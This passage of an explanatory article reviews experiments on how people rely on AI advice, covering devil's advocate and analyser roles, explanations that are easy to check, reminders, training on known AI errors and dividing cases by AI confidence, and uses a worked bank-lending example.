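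With the more accurate AI, people made the best decisions when it simply recommended an answer. They over-relied on it less when it played devil's advocate than when it acted as an analyser, but both roles led them to reject more good advice than a plain recommendation did. With the less accurate AI, the devil's advocate and the analyser both reduced over-reliance, though the devil's advocate again increased under-reliance. The analyser group was the most accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate group.

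Much of this pattern can be explained without any improvement in people's judgement. People followed the recommender most, which helps when the AI is ten points better than they are and hurts when it is 15 points worse. The devil's advocate seems mainly to have made people follow the AI less. With the weaker AI, the analyser may also have helped people judge when to follow it, since both over-reliance and under-reliance were low, but this evidence is weak because each condition had little more than 20 people.

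People were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, whichever AI they had. In this case their dislike roughly matched its performance, since it never gave the best results.

### Making mistakes cheaper to find

A designer can also make an AI's answer easier to check, rather than harder to accept as forcing does. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested their account of over-reliance as a choice. They had 731 people look for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explaining the AI's answer made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Easier explanations and higher pay also reduced over-reliance.

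The last of the five experiments measured how much money people thought different explanations were worth. They valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or were for harder mazes. The same features helped people catch errors, so an intervention can work without being unpopular.

The account also shows why telling staff to check more carefully may achieve little. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile if

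chance of a mistake × loss from the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the bank's AI is wrong in 15% of files, each mistake costs the bank at least 1,500 euros, and a check that would find the mistake takes four minutes of an officer's time, worth four euros. Checking every file would then prevent an average loss of at least 225 euros per file, at a cost of four euros. But the officer has to find the four minutes and doesn't bear the loss. If the screen linked each claim about the caterer to the relevant line of the accounts, the check might take 20 seconds, and the officer's interest would be much closer to the bank's.

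Language models' long answers are often tedious to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a test of three changes to GPT-4o's answers, with 400 people who each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The first change added a reminder to verify the answer, the second coloured the words the model had generated with the lowest probability, and the third gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

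None of the changes made people significantly more accurate on either task. Adding a reminder or leaving out the model's answer led people to give the advice less weight when estimating beans, but their estimates were no better. On the LSAT, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice, and would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. A reminder can't close that gap because it doesn't show where the mistake is. Coloured words do mark specific places to check, but a model can assign low probability to the wording of a sound argument and high probability to the wording of a bad one.

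### Which changes improved discrimination

The table sets out what each experiment found about liking, reliance and decisions.

| Intervention | Trust or liking | Amount of reliance | Decision quality | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking first (Buçinca and colleagues) | Seemed more complex; trust not clearly lower | Lower | Better when the AI was wrong, no change overall | Better at spotting the wrong ingredient |
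| Questions about the AI's plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | People preferred the what-if questions | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Arguments that depend on trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Trust triggered the arguments | Higher at low trust, lower at high trust | Better at both extremes | Better |
| Analyser (Ma and colleagues) | Popular, especially with the weaker AI | Lower | Worse with the stronger AI, possibly better with the weaker | Unclear |
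| Devil's advocate (Ma and colleagues) | Unpopular | Lower | Worse with the stronger AI, no gain with the weaker | No sign of a gain |
| Explanations that are easy to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | People valued them more | Less following of wrong advice | Fewer of the AI's mistakes accepted | Probably better |
| Reminder or missing answer (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | – | Lower for estimates | No change | No sign of a gain |

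The most effective interventions gave people something to compare with the AI's answer, such as their own idea, an opposing reason or a quick way to check. A general warning doesn't do this. In the meal experiment, thinking first helped people tell good advice from bad but didn't improve their decisions overall. A bank that finds a wider gap between how often people follow correct and incorrect advice therefore still has to measure whether their decisions improved.

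### Training on known errors

Another way to help officers is to tell them where the AI tends to go wrong. The invented officer, for example, got 56 of 100 disagreements right by following the AI equally often for all applicants. But the AI was right in 80% of the 60 salaried files and only 30% of the 40 self-employed ones.

Suppose the bank shows this officer a dozen of the system's past mistakes, most of which involve one-off purchases by the self-employed. The officer then follows the AI in 85% of the salaried files and 35% of the self-employed ones, and can expect to get 65 right. If the bank had instead issued a general warning and the officer had followed the AI in 65% of both kinds of file, overall reliance would be the same, but the expected score would be 53, lower than before.

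This calculation shows what training could achieve if officers learned the lesson, but not whether they would. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where payment and feedback together made people better at telling right advice from wrong. This kind of training works only if the AI's mistakes follow a pattern that people can recognise, and it goes out of date when the AI changes. If an update fixed the problem with one-off purchases, officers would be left overriding good advice, so the bank would need to repeat its audit and revise the training with each new version.

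A trust survey might miss the improvement because the trained officer trusts the system more with salaried applicants and less with self-employed ones, so average trust could stay the same.

### Dividing the cases

The bank could also divide the files in advance, so that officers don't have to judge when to defer to the AI. If the AI decided the salaried files and the officer decided the self-employed ones without advice, they would get 76 of the 100 disagreements right, the same as under the best policy.

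Decisions can be divided between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. In the review tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI got 24 of its 25 most confident answers right in each set of 50. Suppose it decided those reviews and people decided the other 25. If people got 82% of theirs right, as they did on beer reviews in general, combined accuracy would be 89%, the same as when people read all 50 with the AI's advice. If people, like the AI, found those reviews harder and got only 74% right, combined accuracy would fall to 85%, barely better than the AI alone.

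Agarwal and colleagues recommended this kind of division for radiologists. It also fits the correlation that Vaccaro and colleagues found between dividing the work and better results.

Dividing the cases between officers and the AI depends less on trust, but no officer sees the AI's share, so an auditor has to sample it for new mistakes. Officers also lose practice on the kinds of files they no longer see, and the files they keep may be the most tiring ones. In lending, the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements would also limit how far the bank could leave decisions to the AI.

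### From crowd workers to professionals

Most of these results come from people who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task for a small payment. They had little reason to check the advice, so the results may exaggerate both how much people over-rely on AI and how much a forced pause helps. Raees and Papangelis found that about 45% of the studies they reviewed used tasks that weren't relevant to the participants' expertise.

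Professionals may instead rely on AI too little. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight, and the practitioners reading MRI scans in another study mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Requiring such people to form a firm opinion before they see the advice could make them even less willing to change their minds. A clinic should find out whether its staff rely on AI too much or too little before it adopts a measure to reduce over-reliance.

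*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that people in high-stakes fields may accept forcing more readily, because those who benefited most from it in the meal experiment were people inclined to think hard. Professionals in these fields may well benefit more. But the participants inclined to think hard trusted and liked the forcing versions less than the immediate display, so the experiment gives no reason to expect professionals to welcome forcing.

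*Adjust for Trust* provides the best evidence here that an intervention can carry over to professionals. Arguments chosen according to the user's trust in the AI helped doctors as well as lay people, but the doctors were diagnosing invented patients online for a bonus of ten cents per right answer. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip the arguments, and one who has seen them every day for a year may no longer read them. A hospital could test for this by planting a few wrong recommendations in the first month and again in the twelfth, and comparing how many its doctors catch.
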